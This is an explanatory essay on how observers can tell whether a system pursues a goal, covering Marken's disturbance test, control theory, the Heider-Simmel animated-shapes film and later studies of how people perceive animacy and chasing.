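# How to tell from observed behaviour whether a system is pursuing a goal: the Heider-Simmel film and the disturbance test

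## What it means to pursue a goal, and what an observer might want to know

Behaviour is goal-directed when it varies as circumstances require to bring about a particular result. People engage in it all day, and some machines do so in a limited way. It can be hard to recognise from the outside, because something pursuing a result and something that merely happens to reach it may move in exactly the same way.

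In *Doing Research on Purpose*, the psychologist Richard Marken (2014) gives the example of a fugitive who is driving and keeps seeing the same car in her mirror. The car may be tailing her, or the person in it may simply live near the place she is going to. The view in the mirror is the same in both cases, but she can find out which is true by turning left and right at random, in ways that no sensible route would require. A car that is tailing her will turn when she turns, while one that shares her route by coincidence will sooner or later carry straight on.

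Her turns can show that the car is probably following her, but they can't prove it. If a stranger's car had an even chance of matching her at each junction, it would match five random turns in a row about once in 32 drives, and ten about once in a thousand. She learns less if the car disappears, since a driver who is following her could get stuck at a red light or drop back after realising that she has noticed him. Marken concludes only that a car that disappears was probably not following her.

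### Romeo and the iron filings

William James (1918) described the same kind of check in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card indefinitely and never move round its edge. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way to her. Similarly, air bubbles rising through a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, although a small dip towards the rim would free them. A frog under the jar swims up, meets the glass, and explores until it has come down and out past the rim. James described what Romeo and the frog show as "the fixed end, the varying means".

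The working idea of goal-directed behaviour is that the end stays the same while the means vary. In William James's example, Romeo is drawn to Juliet as iron filings are drawn to a magnet, and without an obstacle the two look alike because both set off and both arrive. Marken concludes that reaching the goal is necessary but not sufficient for calling behaviour intentional. Even "necessary" seems too strong. A change of means is better evidence than arrival, because a Romeo who meets a wall too high to climb, and tries the gate and then the neighbour's garden, is plainly after Juliet even if he never reaches her.

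James took the pursuit of ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind, but one of his own examples shows the difficulty with this. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If the experimenter then amputates that foot, the frog will often wipe the knee with the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes inferred that the frog's spinal cord was acting for a purpose. James reported their argument without endorsing it. He pointed out that digestion and plant growth also have useful results, which most people attribute to automatic mechanism, and he granted that an outside observer, who cannot perceive another creature's consciousness, might be unable to tell automatic acts from willed ones. The working idea is therefore best kept narrower than James's, concerning only how behaviour changes when circumstances change and not consciousness.

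### Four questions about the car behind

An observer who wonders whether the car behind is "really after her" is asking several things at once:

- Does the behaviour look purposeful?
- Is it goal-directed?
- What is the goal?
- Which agent is bringing the result about?

Whether behaviour looks purposeful depends partly on the observer. People readily see motives even in moving geometrical shapes, as the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed with a short film in 1944. Psychologists call it attribution when an observer assigns a movement to an agent, or a motive to that agent. Watching can also fail to settle whether behaviour is purposeful. Marken suggests asking a friend to keep a fingertip lined up with yours while you move your finger about. You can see the friend's movements either as effects of your own or as the friend's way of staying near your finger.

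Whether behaviour is goal-directed depends on what would happen if circumstances were different, and a single undisturbed run does not show this. In the tailing example, the driver who only shares the route also has a goal. He is driving home, and if roadworks close his street he will take another. He is not following anyone, so his presence in her mirror is a side effect, meaning a result of his actions that he is not acting to bring about. An observer who has established that he has a goal therefore still needs to find out which goal it is.

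Suppose the car does stay with her through the random turns. Its driver may be trying to keep a certain distance from her or just to keep her in sight. The turns threaten both results, so following her through them doesn't show which one the driver is after. She could test this by speeding up on a long empty road, which changes the distance but leaves her in plain view. A driver who was holding the distance would speed up as well, while one who only wanted to see her could let the gap grow. The same problem arises whenever one act has several results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* gives the case of someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. An onlooker sees both results and needs a further reason to pick one as the aim.

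An observer may need to ask which agent is responsible for a result, because more than one party can affect it. If two cars stay twenty metres apart, the driver behind may be keeping the gap steady, or the driver in front may be doing so by easing off whenever the other falls back. A tow rope would hold the same gap with neither driver trying. Marken built an on-screen demonstration of this problem, in which three cars trail a sports car, each at its own constant distance. Only one is following the sports car, and the other two are running along the same path at the same speed, but a viewer would say that all three are following it.

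### Negative feedback and the thermostat

Control engineering offers a mechanism for reaching a fixed end by varying means, and terms for describing it. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and compares it with a setting, say 68°F (20°C). If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the heater, which warms the room and goes off as the difference shrinks. If the room is too warm, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner instead. In each case the difference triggers an action that reduces it, which engineers call negative feedback. If the same parts were wired the wrong way round, so that a cold room started the air conditioner, every small departure from 68°F would grow.

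In this example, room temperature is the *controlled variable*, the feature of the world, as the system perceives it, that the system keeps near a chosen state. The *reference state* is the value at which the system acts to keep that variable, here 68°F. The *output* is what the system does to affect the variable, which for a thermostat is switching the heater and the air conditioner on and off. A *disturbance* is an influence on the variable that does not come from the system, such as a cold night or a roomful of guests. Marken applies the same terms to the tailing driver. His controlled variable is the distance between the cars, his reference state is "close behind", his output is the direction in which he steers, and her turns are the disturbances. The qualification "as the system perceives it" matters because a lit match held under the thermostat's sensor will make the air conditioner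 come on even if the room is already cold.

Cruise control in a car shows what pursuing a goal looks like from outside. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, describes a car set to 65 miles per hour. At 70, the car is going five miles per hour too fast, and the system closes the throttle until the error is gone. Hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer or a leaking tyre would otherwise change the speed, but the system can correct for all of them by sensing only speed. An observer can therefore predict quite well when the car will arrive, but can hardly predict how much fuel it will burn, because fuel use has to vary to keep the speed constant.

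Control is easy to miss because the controlled variable barely changes and so attracts no attention, while the output changes a great deal. Someone who recorded only the hills and the throttle would find that hills cause fuel to flow, and might look no further. In *The nature of behavior*, Marken (1988) argues that behavioural scientists have made this mistake, and that behaviour looks like a response to stimulation when one ignores reference states and resistance to disturbance. He also claims that everything we call behaviour involves control, which is a much stronger claim that examples like the thermostat do not establish.

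The link between feedback and purpose goes back at least to Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They counted behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and admitted that the wording was vague. A target-seeking torpedo qualified, but a clock did not, because its orderly movement heads for no final condition. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, objects that seeming to head for a goal is not enough, since iron filings drawn to a magnet seem to do the same. This is a fair objection to their definition, but less fair to the narrower class they cared most about, behaviour governed moment by moment by the remaining distance from the goal. The filings' movement is not governed in that way.

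Their paper also describes a harder case, in which a snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog can alter the movement once it has begun. If the frog moves in that instant, the snake will miss without correcting its strike. Anyone who judged by the strike alone would class the snake with the filings. But if one watches for longer, and the snake turns towards the frog's new position and strikes again, its means do vary. Whether behaviour counts as goal-directed can thus depend on how long one watches and on whether the disturbance comes when the system can respond.

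### Why a goal need not act from the future

An old problem with explaining an action by its goal is that a later event seems to cause an earlier one. Romeo climbs the wall to be with Juliet, but he will be with her only after he has climbed it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was the chief reason teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had been discredited. They proposed keeping the concept of purpose without the backward causation.

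The thermostat shows how that is possible. At each moment its output depends on the present reading and the present setting, not on the warm room of an hour later. If the heater is broken, the thermostat will keep switching it on all night although the room never warms up, and an event that never happens cannot have caused anything. The causation is unusual because it runs in a loop, with the heater affecting the temperature and the temperature affecting the heater, but each cause still comes before its effect.

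James wrote that in intelligent agents the idea of the unrealised end helps to determine what they do, and an idea is something a person has in the present. But as Marken points out, James had no explanation of how such behaviour is possible. The engineer and physicist William Powers offered one in perceptual control theory, which holds that organisms act to control what they perceive, not what they do. On this theory, the standard is a signal inside the nervous system, and the organism acts on the difference between that signal and its current perception.

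How an observer can learn a system's target depends on where that target is set. Anyone can read a thermostat's target temperature on its dial, and whoever turns the dial chooses it. A human driver has no dial showing the speed he is trying to keep, so an observer has to infer it from what he does, or ask him and hope he answers honestly. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out that he may slow down at a speed sign or speed up to annoy his passenger. The idea that people contain reference signals of the kind Powers described is also a hypothesis about brains, and the thermostat proves only that a system can pursue a result without the future affecting the present.

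### Goals and intentions

Marken uses "intention" for the state of a variable that a system acts to maintain. Philosophers usually mean more by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three uses of the word: intending to do something later, doing one thing with the intention of achieving another, and doing something intentionally. Most accounts tie these uses to an agent's reasons. Donald Davidson at first explained the intention with which someone acts by their favouring a kind of action and believing that what they are doing is of that kind. He later accepted that a person can intend to do something without having taken any step towards it. Michael Bratman stresses commitment, which is more than a strong desire.

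The two notions do not always coincide. A reviewer may intend to write about a book she has not yet opened, when there is no output for an observer to watch and nothing to disturb. A thermostat has output and a reference state, but whether it has intentions is disputed. In a case that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisoned and carries on pumping. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires the harm. If somebody switched the supply to clean water, he would presumably go on pumping, which suggests that he is not acting to secure the poisoning but does not show whether he poisoned the household intentionally.

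"Goal-directed", as defined above, implies nothing about beliefs, plans or reasons. There is some reason to start from this simpler notion. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary kinds of agency. We can leave open for now whether intention in the richer sense is an elaborate form of goal-directedness or something else.

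The evidence bears unevenly on the four questions. Viewers' descriptions of films, and experiments that alter one feature of a movement at a time, mostly show what looks purposeful. Disturbance experiments help show whether something is pursuing a result, which result, and who is producing it. Powers turned the driver's trick of making random turns into a procedure he called the Test for the Controlled Variable. Accuracy studies score observers' judgements against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the goal really was. Philosophers have argued over whether resisting disturbance is enough to count as having a goal. Other researchers have written formal models that infer, from a record of actions, the goal that would make those actions most probable, and some researchers now change an AI system's situation to see which result it keeps producing.

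## What viewers said about the Heider-Simmel film

In the early 1940s, most research on how people judge one another tested whether their judgements were correct. Psychologists showed people faces without the surrounding situation and checked whether they inferred the right emotion. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) instead showed a situation without faces and did not score anyone's answers as right or wrong. They wanted to know which features of a display lead viewers to interpret it one way rather than another, as researchers already did for colour and movement.

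### The film

The film lasts about two and a half minutes. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move about at various speeds. The only other thing on screen is a rectangle, the "house", with a section that opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard and laid them on a horizontal plate of translucent glass, with a light above it and a mirror below that reflected the image into a camera. They exposed a frame, moved the shapes a short distance by hand, and exposed the next.

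The large triangle moves to the house, opens the door, goes in and closes it. The small triangle and the disc appear and move around near the door. The large triangle comes out towards the small one, and the two hit each other until the small triangle stands motionless against the wall. Meanwhile, the disc moves into the house. The large triangle then goes in too and shuts the door. It rushes at the disc several times, and the disc darts to a different corner each time. The small triangle moves along the outside wall and opens the door, the disc comes out, and together they close the door with the large triangle inside. The small triangle and the disc circle each other outside, touching several times, while the large triangle fails to open the door. When it gets out, it follows them twice round the house. They leave the picture, and the large triangle hits the walls until they break.

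The film is hard to summarise without words like "rushes". Heider and Simmel used "fight", "wins" and "chases" in their list of scenes, and explained that a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to follow. Their viewers faced the same difficulty, so a viewer who wrote that one shape chased another may have had a vivid impression of a chase, or may just have picked the shortest description.

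### What the viewers wrote

Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women and gave them as long as they liked to write. They asked 34 of the women only to "write down what happened in the picture". One of them described almost everything geometrically, as a rectangle, an opening at its corner, and a circle moving in and out. Near the end, even she called the large triangle "he" and wrote that he broke through the sides after "finding no opening".

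The other 33 described animate beings. Two saw birds and most saw people, and 19 of the women wrote a connected story. In one account that the researchers considered typical, a man has arranged to meet a girl and she arrives with another man. The men fight, the girl takes refuge in the room, and the first man follows her in. After she and the other man escape, the first man is too blinded by rage to open his own door. In all 33 reports, the triangles fight, the large one is shut in and tries to get out, it later chases the other two, and the shapes move the door rather than being moved by it.

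Another of these women wrote a mock melodrama about a villain, a hero and his "sweet circle", and apologised for having missed the exact conversation. She was clearly joking. Her report is good evidence that the film lends itself to a story about people, but it isn't evidence that she believed the cardboard shapes were people.

Before the film began, Heider and Simmel told another 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons. Afterwards they opened a sealed sheet and answered ten questions, starting with what kind of person each shape was. The most common kinds of answer were as follows (one woman could give more than one kind):

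| Shape | Description | Women, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Large triangle | Aggressive, bad-tempered, a bully, domineering | 35 (97%) |
| Large triangle | Strong, forceful | 5 (14%) |
| Small triangle | Brave, defiant, spirited | 17 (47%) |
| Small triangle | Sly, clever | 13 (36%) |
| Disc | Frightened, meek, dependent | 27 (75%) |
| Disc | Female | 22 (61%) |

The figure of 97% is less surprising than it looks, because the women had already accepted that the large triangle was a person, and the category is broad enough to include "irritable" and "possessive". It shows how far viewers agree about a character once they have been told that there is one. Still, viewers almost always called the large triangle a bully, whatever they thought had started the fight. Two women thought that the small triangle and the disc had provoked it by teasing, which might have excused the large triangle. Heider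 and Simmel suggest that viewers saw a bully because of how the large triangle fights, since it keeps hitting its opponent until the opponent is pinned against the wall.

Viewers agreed less about why the triangles fought, and the two-and-a-half-minute film fit all of their explanations. Half of them (18) saw two men fighting over a woman, and three more thought the fight was over the disc but mentioned no romance. Eleven attributed the fight to the large triangle's personality, including one who saw a witch trying to catch two children. Two blamed teasing, one woman thought the small triangle and the disc wanted to regain a house that the large triangle had taken from them, and one viewer saw an angry mother punishing her children for coming home late.

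Some of the agreement among viewers came from the questions. A viewer who has to answer "Why did the two triangles fight?" will put a fight in her story. The women given neutral instructions reported a fight without this prompt, so their reports are better evidence that viewers saw one. Answers varied more when the question suggested less. When Heider and Simmel asked what the small triangle and the disc did while the large triangle was shut in, eight women said the pair were happy and three said they kissed. The others mostly described the movements or skipped ahead to the escape.

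The remaining 44 women saw the film in reverse. They were also told to see the shapes as persons, but they answered only the questions about the three characters and the story. All but two interpreted the movements as human actions, though their stories varied so much that Heider and Simmel did not try to count them. In one, Man struggles with Woman, Evil and Fate. In another, a prisoner's would-be killers put him back in his cell and he slips out unnoticed. In a third, a husband and wife argue over their child. The shapes and their sizes were the same in both versions, so size alone can't explain why viewers of the forward film agreed so closely, and the order of events must also have mattered.

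### Which shape seems to cause the movement

Heider and Simmel explained why viewers agreed on some points and disagreed on others in terms of causal origin, the figure that a viewer sees as the source of a movement. They compared this to colour perception, in which a viewer can attribute the colour of a patch to the object or to the light falling on it. Similarly, when two shapes move in relation to each other, a viewer can attribute the movement to either one.

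The order of movements determines which triangle viewers see as hitting the other. The large triangle moves quickly up to the small one and stops on contact, and at that moment the small triangle starts moving in the same direction. Viewers see the large triangle knocking the small one back, probably partly because the second movement continues the line of the first. When the film runs in reverse, the small triangle moves first, and viewers see it hit the large one.

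The door and the shape touching it move at the same time, so the order of events does not show which one moves the other. All the viewers nevertheless saw the shapes moving the door, even in the reversed film, where a push that shuts the door becomes a pull that opens it. Heider and Simmel's explanation is that the shapes move by themselves in the rest of the film and the door never does. They argue that if the door had moved alone in other scenes and the large triangle never had, viewers would have seen the door push the triangle. This prediction is plausible, but they did not make a film to test it.

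When the large triangle rushes at the disc inside the house, the disc jumps to another corner before the triangle arrives, so the two never touch. Of the 36 women who answered questions about the forward film, 27 said that the triangle chased, cornered or attacked the disc, and 33 said that the disc was fleeing or avoiding it. Again, the shape that moves first tends to look like the cause. When the film is shown in reverse, the disc moves first. Only four viewers interpreted the reversed scene, and three of them saw the disc as the cause. One of the three thought it was trying to drive the triangle out of the house. Heider and Simmel call this a case of *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, the assumption that whatever came first caused what came next.

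### Chasing or leading

The hardest combination to interpret is two shapes that start moving at the same time and in the same direction, one behind the other, without touching. Both move under their own power, and the movement fits two descriptions. Viewers who take the back shape as the origin of the movement see it chasing the front one, while those who take the front shape as the origin see it leading the other.

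Heider and Simmel give the example of two animals running one behind the other through high grass. If a rabbit is in front and a dog is behind, people see a chase. If a big rabbit runs ahead of a small one, they see the big one leading and the small one following. People use what they know about dogs and rabbits to interpret a movement that might be identical in both cases.

In the forward version of the film, the large triangle follows the other two shapes twice round the house, and almost all viewers said it was chasing them. By then they had seen it win a fight with the small triangle and rush at the disc, so they had reason to think it was stronger than the pair and hostile to them. In the reversed version, the large triangle is in front, and the scene comes near the beginning, before the fight. Of the 42 women who saw the shapes in the reversed version as persons, only 13 dealt with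 the scene explicitly, and only nine of those made clear which shapes they thought were causing the movement. Four saw the small triangle and the disc chasing the large triangle, and five saw the large triangle leading them.

Each of these nine women gave the large triangle a character that fits her reading of the scene. The four who saw a chase said it had done wrong, or was timid, cowardly or cautious. The five who saw it leading the others described someone more in charge. One described a businessman showing the others a house he hoped to sell, another a stubborn landlord with a house to let, and another a playful bully luring them inside. Heider and Simmel conclude that viewers make an ambiguous scene fit the rest of their story. That may well be right, but a woman who happened to see a chase could also have called the large triangle a coward for that reason. All the women wrote after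 watching the whole film twice, so we can't tell from their reports which idea came first, and there are only nine reports.

Two animals running in file may also both be heading for the same gap in a hedge, with neither chasing nor leading the other, just as a driver behind a fugitive may live along her route. With live animals, an observer could get in the way of one and see whether the other adjusts, but a viewer can't do this with a finished film.

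### What the shapes seem to want

Viewers can agree about which shape a movement originates from and still disagree about its motive. Heider and Simmel wrote, "We cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves." In their example, a circle entering a house could be going in to hide or to look for something, or another figure could be forcing or luring it in.

Most viewers of the forward film thought the disc entered the house to hide. Of the 14 women with neutral instructions who explained its entry, 11 said that it was hiding or running for shelter, two that the large triangle pushed it in, and one that it did not want to be with the large triangle. Among the women who were asked "Why did the circle go into the house?", 33 of 36 mentioned fear or protection. One said that the disc went in to lure the large triangle into a trap. The disc's path is the same under all these explanations.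 Heider and Simmel attribute the general agreement to the fight outside and to the way the disc moves just before it enters.

Viewers can also infer a motive from later events. Nine of the women given neutral instructions explained why the large triangle goes into the house after the fight, and all nine said it was going in after the disc. Heider and Simmel think these viewers drew on the next scene, in which the triangle rushes at the disc. The women knew about that scene because they had seen the whole film, but an observer watching events as they happen would have to guess what comes next.

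Heider and Simmel had purposes in making the film, but the cardboard shapes had none, so there was no correct answer for the viewers to find. The shapes move in the same way at every showing. Whether the large triangle would have turned left if the disc had gone left depends only on what Heider and Simmel would have done with it. The descriptions are therefore evidence about how movement looks to people and what makes it look that way. The viewers were all undergraduate women in the 1940s, so the experiments can't show whether men, or people of other ages, would have seen a love triangle as often.

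### Later viewers

Greenberg and Strickland (1973), in *"Apparent Behavior" Revisited*, showed the film to new viewers and replaced the written descriptions with adjective scales for how active, how powerful and how good or bad each shape seemed. The ratings supported the 1944 findings. Many researchers have gone on using the film, but their results might depend on its peculiarities. Ratajska, Brown and Chabris (2020), in *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, made 32 new colour videos, each with its own social plot, and asked 66 people to write down what they saw. These viewers also described the shapes in social terms without prompting. *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research in this area, notes that the new clips lasted only 13 to 23 seconds and that their plots went beyond conflict.

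This shows that the effect does not require two and a half minutes or a fight. But Ratajska and her co-authors designed every clip to depict a social plot, so their results do not show how often viewers see moving shapes as people when nobody has designed the movement to look social. Even among their clips, some drew many more social descriptions than others.

Marañes, Gutierrez and Serrano (2024), in *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution*, recreated the original film and showed it to 53 people with an average age of about 24. Of the viewers, 27 watched on an ordinary screen and 26 in a virtual-reality headset. They first described, without guidance, what had happened. The experimenters then asked them to imagine that the shapes were acting as humans, played the film again, and asked them to tell the story and answer more detailed questions. Two people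 coded the transcripts, in part by rating from 0 to 6 how much social meaning each viewer gave to the shapes.

Viewers at the screen averaged 2.2 on this scale after the first showing and 3.5 after the second, while those in headsets went from 2.3 to 4.2. The proportion of statements unrelated to the social plot, such as remarks about figures spinning round, fell from 55% to 26% at the screen and from 47% to 23% in the headsets. The instruction to see persons probably contributed to this, but everyone had also seen the film once before. The design can't separate the two influences.

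Marañes and colleagues report that the unprompted descriptions differed somewhat from those of 1944, whereas the prompted ones, given at the screen, matched. They suggest that people who have grown up with computer graphics expect something more elaborate and are less ready to engage with plain shapes. A simpler possibility is that the change in procedure affected the descriptions. The 1944 viewers saw the film twice before writing anything, while the 2024 viewers gave their unprompted account aloud after a single showing. Either difference could make a first description less like a story.

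The prompted viewers still thought badly of the large triangle. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the nicest, those at the screen gave it 2.9, the small triangle 4.4 and the disc 5.0. In Greenberg and Strickland's study, the small triangle was rated the nicest. Marañes and colleagues wonder whether viewers fifty years ago admired the small triangle for defending the disc, while viewers today prefer the disc because it stays out of the fight. This is a guess, and they used a shortened version of the questionnaire, but different observers could make different moral judgements of the same movements.

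The display also affected how often viewers used emotional language. Among those who wore headsets, the share of relevant statements containing emotional terms rose from 23% in the first description to 40% in the second. Among those who watched on a screen, it rose only from 28% to 31%. But both groups gave the shapes similar characters, and both looked longest at the large triangle and least at the disc.

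Instructions also affect how children describe moving shapes, and they seem to affect the youngest children most. In *Children's Perception of Animacy* (Hofrichter, 2021), children aged five to nine described moving shapes after hearing different instructions. The nine-year-olds used more animate phrases than the five-year-olds, and their descriptions depended less on the instructions.

### Viewers who describe the shapes differently

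A few people with brain damage do not tell the usual kind of story about the film. In *Impaired spontaneous anthropomorphizing despite intact perception and social knowledge*, Heberlein and Adolphs (2004) showed it to a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain. The amygdala is a group of nuclei in the temporal lobe that helps process emotional and social information. The patient described the film in geometrical terms. As the title indicates, the patient could see normally and knew about social life, so the patient seems to have lacked the spontaneous tendency to see the moving shapes as people.

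One patient can't show what the amygdala does in general. Waytz and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, tested three people with damage to one part of it, the basolateral amygdala. They distinguished attributing human qualities in response to a social cue, such as a face, from attributing them because of what one knows or imagines, as when someone treats a machine as alive. They concluded that the basolateral amygdala is necessary for attributing human qualities when there are no social cues, which is narrower than claiming that people need an amygdala to see anything as a person.

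Factors other than the amygdala also affect how viewers describe such films. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* describes a man with severe memory problems who watched an animation of the Heider-Simmel kind. Unlike the comparison viewers, he used no animate nouns and mentioned no internal states. Yet his results were normal or nearly normal on several standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. A viewer who gives a geometrical description may therefore be able to reason about minds but not have done so when asked what he saw.

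The largest body of clinical work concerns autism. Klin (2000), in *Attributing social meaning to ambiguous visual stimuli*, asked 60 adolescents and adults with IQs in the normal range to describe the 1944 film. Twenty had autism, twenty had Asperger syndrome (then a separate diagnosis), and twenty had neither. The participants with autism or Asperger syndrome identified about a quarter of the story's social elements, and about a third of their attributions were irrelevant to the story. They rarely used appropriate words for mental states and had trouble inferring personalities from the shapes' movements. Their scores were unrelated to verbal IQ, so a general difficulty with language probably does not explain them.

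Bowler and Thommen (2000), in *Attribution of mechanical and social causality to animated displays*, showed children short displays in which one shape either launched another by striking it or prompted it to react as if intentionally. The children with autism distinguished the two as well as children of the same age, IQ and verbal ability. Difficulty with Klin's task, which requires viewers to choose what matters in a long sequence and turn it into a story, therefore does not necessarily mean that autistic people cannot tell a push from an intentional act.

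Abell, Happé and Frith (2000) introduced a different set of animations, in which two triangles dance, chase, or coax and trick each other. Researchers who used these clips generally found that autistic viewers described mental states less often and less accurately than other viewers. The difference in accuracy may matter more than the difference in frequency. Rudacille (2011), in *Animated theory*, reported on work in which autistic people used more expressive language about the triangles than the comparison group but gave inaccurate descriptions.

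"Accurate" here means that a description matches the plot the animators intended. Heider and Simmel deliberately did not judge whether descriptions were correct, but later researchers did, using the script as the standard. That standard makes sense for studying whether someone grasps a story that most people grasp. But it measures agreement with the animators. The triangles were not trying to do anything, so a viewer who disagrees with the animators has not misjudged the triangles' goals.

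The scores also depend on who does the scoring. Marañes and colleagues used Klin's scheme in their 2024 study, and 55% of the statements that their viewers at the screen made after the first showing were irrelevant to the plot. Klin reported only a third for people with autism or Asperger syndrome, yet none of the 2024 viewers reported a neurodivergent diagnosis. Most likely, the two teams judged relevance differently, or people stray from the plot more when they talk. It is safer to compare groups within one study than percentages across studies.

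The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes a study in which viewers without a diagnosis sometimes disagreed with the researchers about which animations were social. Some of this disagreement appears to reflect lasting differences between people. Varrier and Finn (2026) measured how people's social impressions of simple displays changed with the displays' visual features, and found a pattern distinctive to each person and stable over time. Researchers can't tell from the 1944 film which features a given viewer relies on, because speed, contact, timing and the surrounding events all change together between scenes. To find out, an experimenter has to change one of them and keep the others constant.

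## Controlled displays: what makes a moving shape look purposeful

Heider and Simmel's large triangle rushes at the disc in a straight line just after winning a fight. To find out which features like these make a movement look purposeful, later psychologists built very simple displays and varied one feature at a time.

They also had viewers perform a task instead of telling a story, such as picking out a chase among several identical discs or keeping their own disc away from a pursuer. In these tasks, the viewer's choice of words no longer matters.

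### One dot on an empty screen

Tremoulet and Feldman (2000), in *Perception of animacy from the motion of a single object*, used one small shape crossing a blank field. It moved in a straight line, changed speed and direction at the same instant, and continued in another straight line. Viewers who did not know the experiment's purpose rated how alive the shape looked. Their ratings rose with the size of the speed change and the sharpness of the turn. They also rated a rectangle higher when its long axis lined up with its path than when the axis was at an angle to the path.

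Tremoulet and Feldman favoured the explanation that people call an object alive when its movement would otherwise be unlikely in that setting. A dot that speeds up and swerves on an empty screen has no visible cause. If this is right, supplying a cause should weaken the impression, and it does. *Motion context and animacy*, a follow-up experiment, repeated the earlier result and then added a motionless rectangle. When the dot changed course just as it reached the rectangle, viewers tended not to see the change as intentional, even if the new path was not the one physics would predict from a bounce.

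Tremoulet and Feldman (2006) extended this work to moving paddles in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*. Animacy ratings again fell when a paddle seemed to have knocked the target into its new path, but other surroundings could raise them. Because these ratings rose and fell with the intention viewers attributed to the target, Tremoulet and Feldman concluded that seeing something as alive involves, and may require, crediting it with some minimal mental capacity.

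Schultz and Bülthoff (2013), in *Parametric animacy percept evoked by a single moving dot mimicking natural stimuli*, wanted to make a dot look alive without any surroundings. They wrote an equation for its movement in which one number, β, shifts the motion from that of a leaf in the wind (β = 0) to that of a fly (β = 1). Two sine waves, scaled by 0.61 + 1.22β, bend the dot's path, so the bends are three times as large for the fly as for the leaf. Seven simulated gusts of wind, scaled by 1.1 − β, also push the dot during each clip, and these are eleven times as strong for the leaf as for the fly. Schultz and Bülthoff adjusted everything else by eye until the dot looked right to them and their colleagues.

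The experimenters asked 56 people to imagine looking through a window at moving objects, half of them animate, and to classify 60 clips of 3.3 seconds each. Of the 56 viewers, 38 reliably judged the fly more animate than the leaf, and five judged the reverse. Because viewers had been told that half the objects were animate, the experiment is better evidence of how people sort such movements than of whether they would have thought of life unprompted. But in interviews afterwards, viewers brought up flying insects and things blown about by the wind, although nobody had mentioned insects or leaves to them. Judgements changed gradually across intermediate values of β.

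The "fly" had no destination, since its path came from two waves and some random noise. This counts slightly against the view that animacy requires intention, although viewers may well assume that a fly wants something without having any idea what. A shape can therefore look alive without seeming to have a particular purpose, and a second object on the screen helps to suggest one.

### Chasing

In *The psychophysics of chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) showed viewers one disc, the "wolf", chasing another, the "sheep", among identical discs that were not chasing anything. Viewers had to find the chase. The experimenters mainly varied how directly the wolf pursued the sheep, which they called chasing subtlety. At 0° the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, while at 30° it could head anywhere within 30° of the sheep on either side.

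Viewers found the chase easily when the angle was small, but their performance dropped steeply as it grew. The wolf's progress drops much more slowly. If it chooses its headings evenly from the permitted range, and the sheep is some way off, its average speed towards the sheep is its full speed multiplied by sin θ/θ, where θ is the subtlety in radians:

| Chasing subtlety | Average speed towards the sheep |
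|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 95% |
| 60° | 83% |
| 90° | 64% |
| 180° | 0% |

A wolf that strays by up to 60° is therefore still an effective hunter, but it no longer looks much like one.

In a second task, participants steered the sheep themselves and tried to avoid a wolf that they could recognise only by its movement. They escaped fairly easily from a wolf that came straight at them, because they saw it coming. They also escaped from one that wandered so much that it hardly pursued them. The dangerous wolves followed the sheep closely enough to catch it but strayed enough from a direct path to go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues called this stalking.

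The large triangle in Heider and Simmel's 1944 film moves identically at every showing, but the wolf's program in this game used the sheep's current position, so if the player dodged left, the wolf's headings shifted left too. The stalking wolf was goal-directed in the narrow sense, yet people who had every reason to look for it failed to notice it.

Real pursuers also stop and start. Gao and Scholl (2011), in *Chasing vs. stalking*, had participants steer the sheep again, but now interrupted the wolf's pursuit. During the interruptions the wolf stood still, jiggled on the spot or moved about randomly, and the other discs did the same so that the interruption would not reveal which disc was the wolf. Only random movement greatly impaired people's ability to detect the chase, and only when it came in long stretches. The same total amount of random movement did much less harm when it was broken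 into short pieces. Apparently people see a pause as more compatible with chasing than a period of movement in other directions.

This is roughly how a fugitive would judge the car in the mirror. The fugitive learns little when the car stops at a red light, but a car that spends five minutes driving round another neighbourhood appears not to be following. A careful pursuer could take such a detour deliberately to avoid suspicion.

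The wolf's angle might have such a steep effect partly because these displays are so bare. *Perceiving animacy through schematic intuitive physics* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog on a lead that moves erratically while it chases a cat. People typically recognise the chase even though the dog's path isn't direct. Someone who can see the lead can explain the detours, but nothing on an open screen explains why a disc swerves. So the angle at which people stop seeing a chase in the laboratory probably shouldn't be taken as a general limit on what they can recognise.

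### Hunters that are not hunting

Gao and colleagues had also found that a chase is easier to see if the wolf faces the sheep. In *The wolfpack effect* (2010), Gao, McCarthy and Scholl removed the chase and kept the facing. Arrowhead-shaped darts moved about at random, each turning so that it always pointed at a moving disc. The darts seemed to be hunting the disc as a pack. When the experimenters turned the darts by 90°, so that their sides faced the disc, the impression went away.

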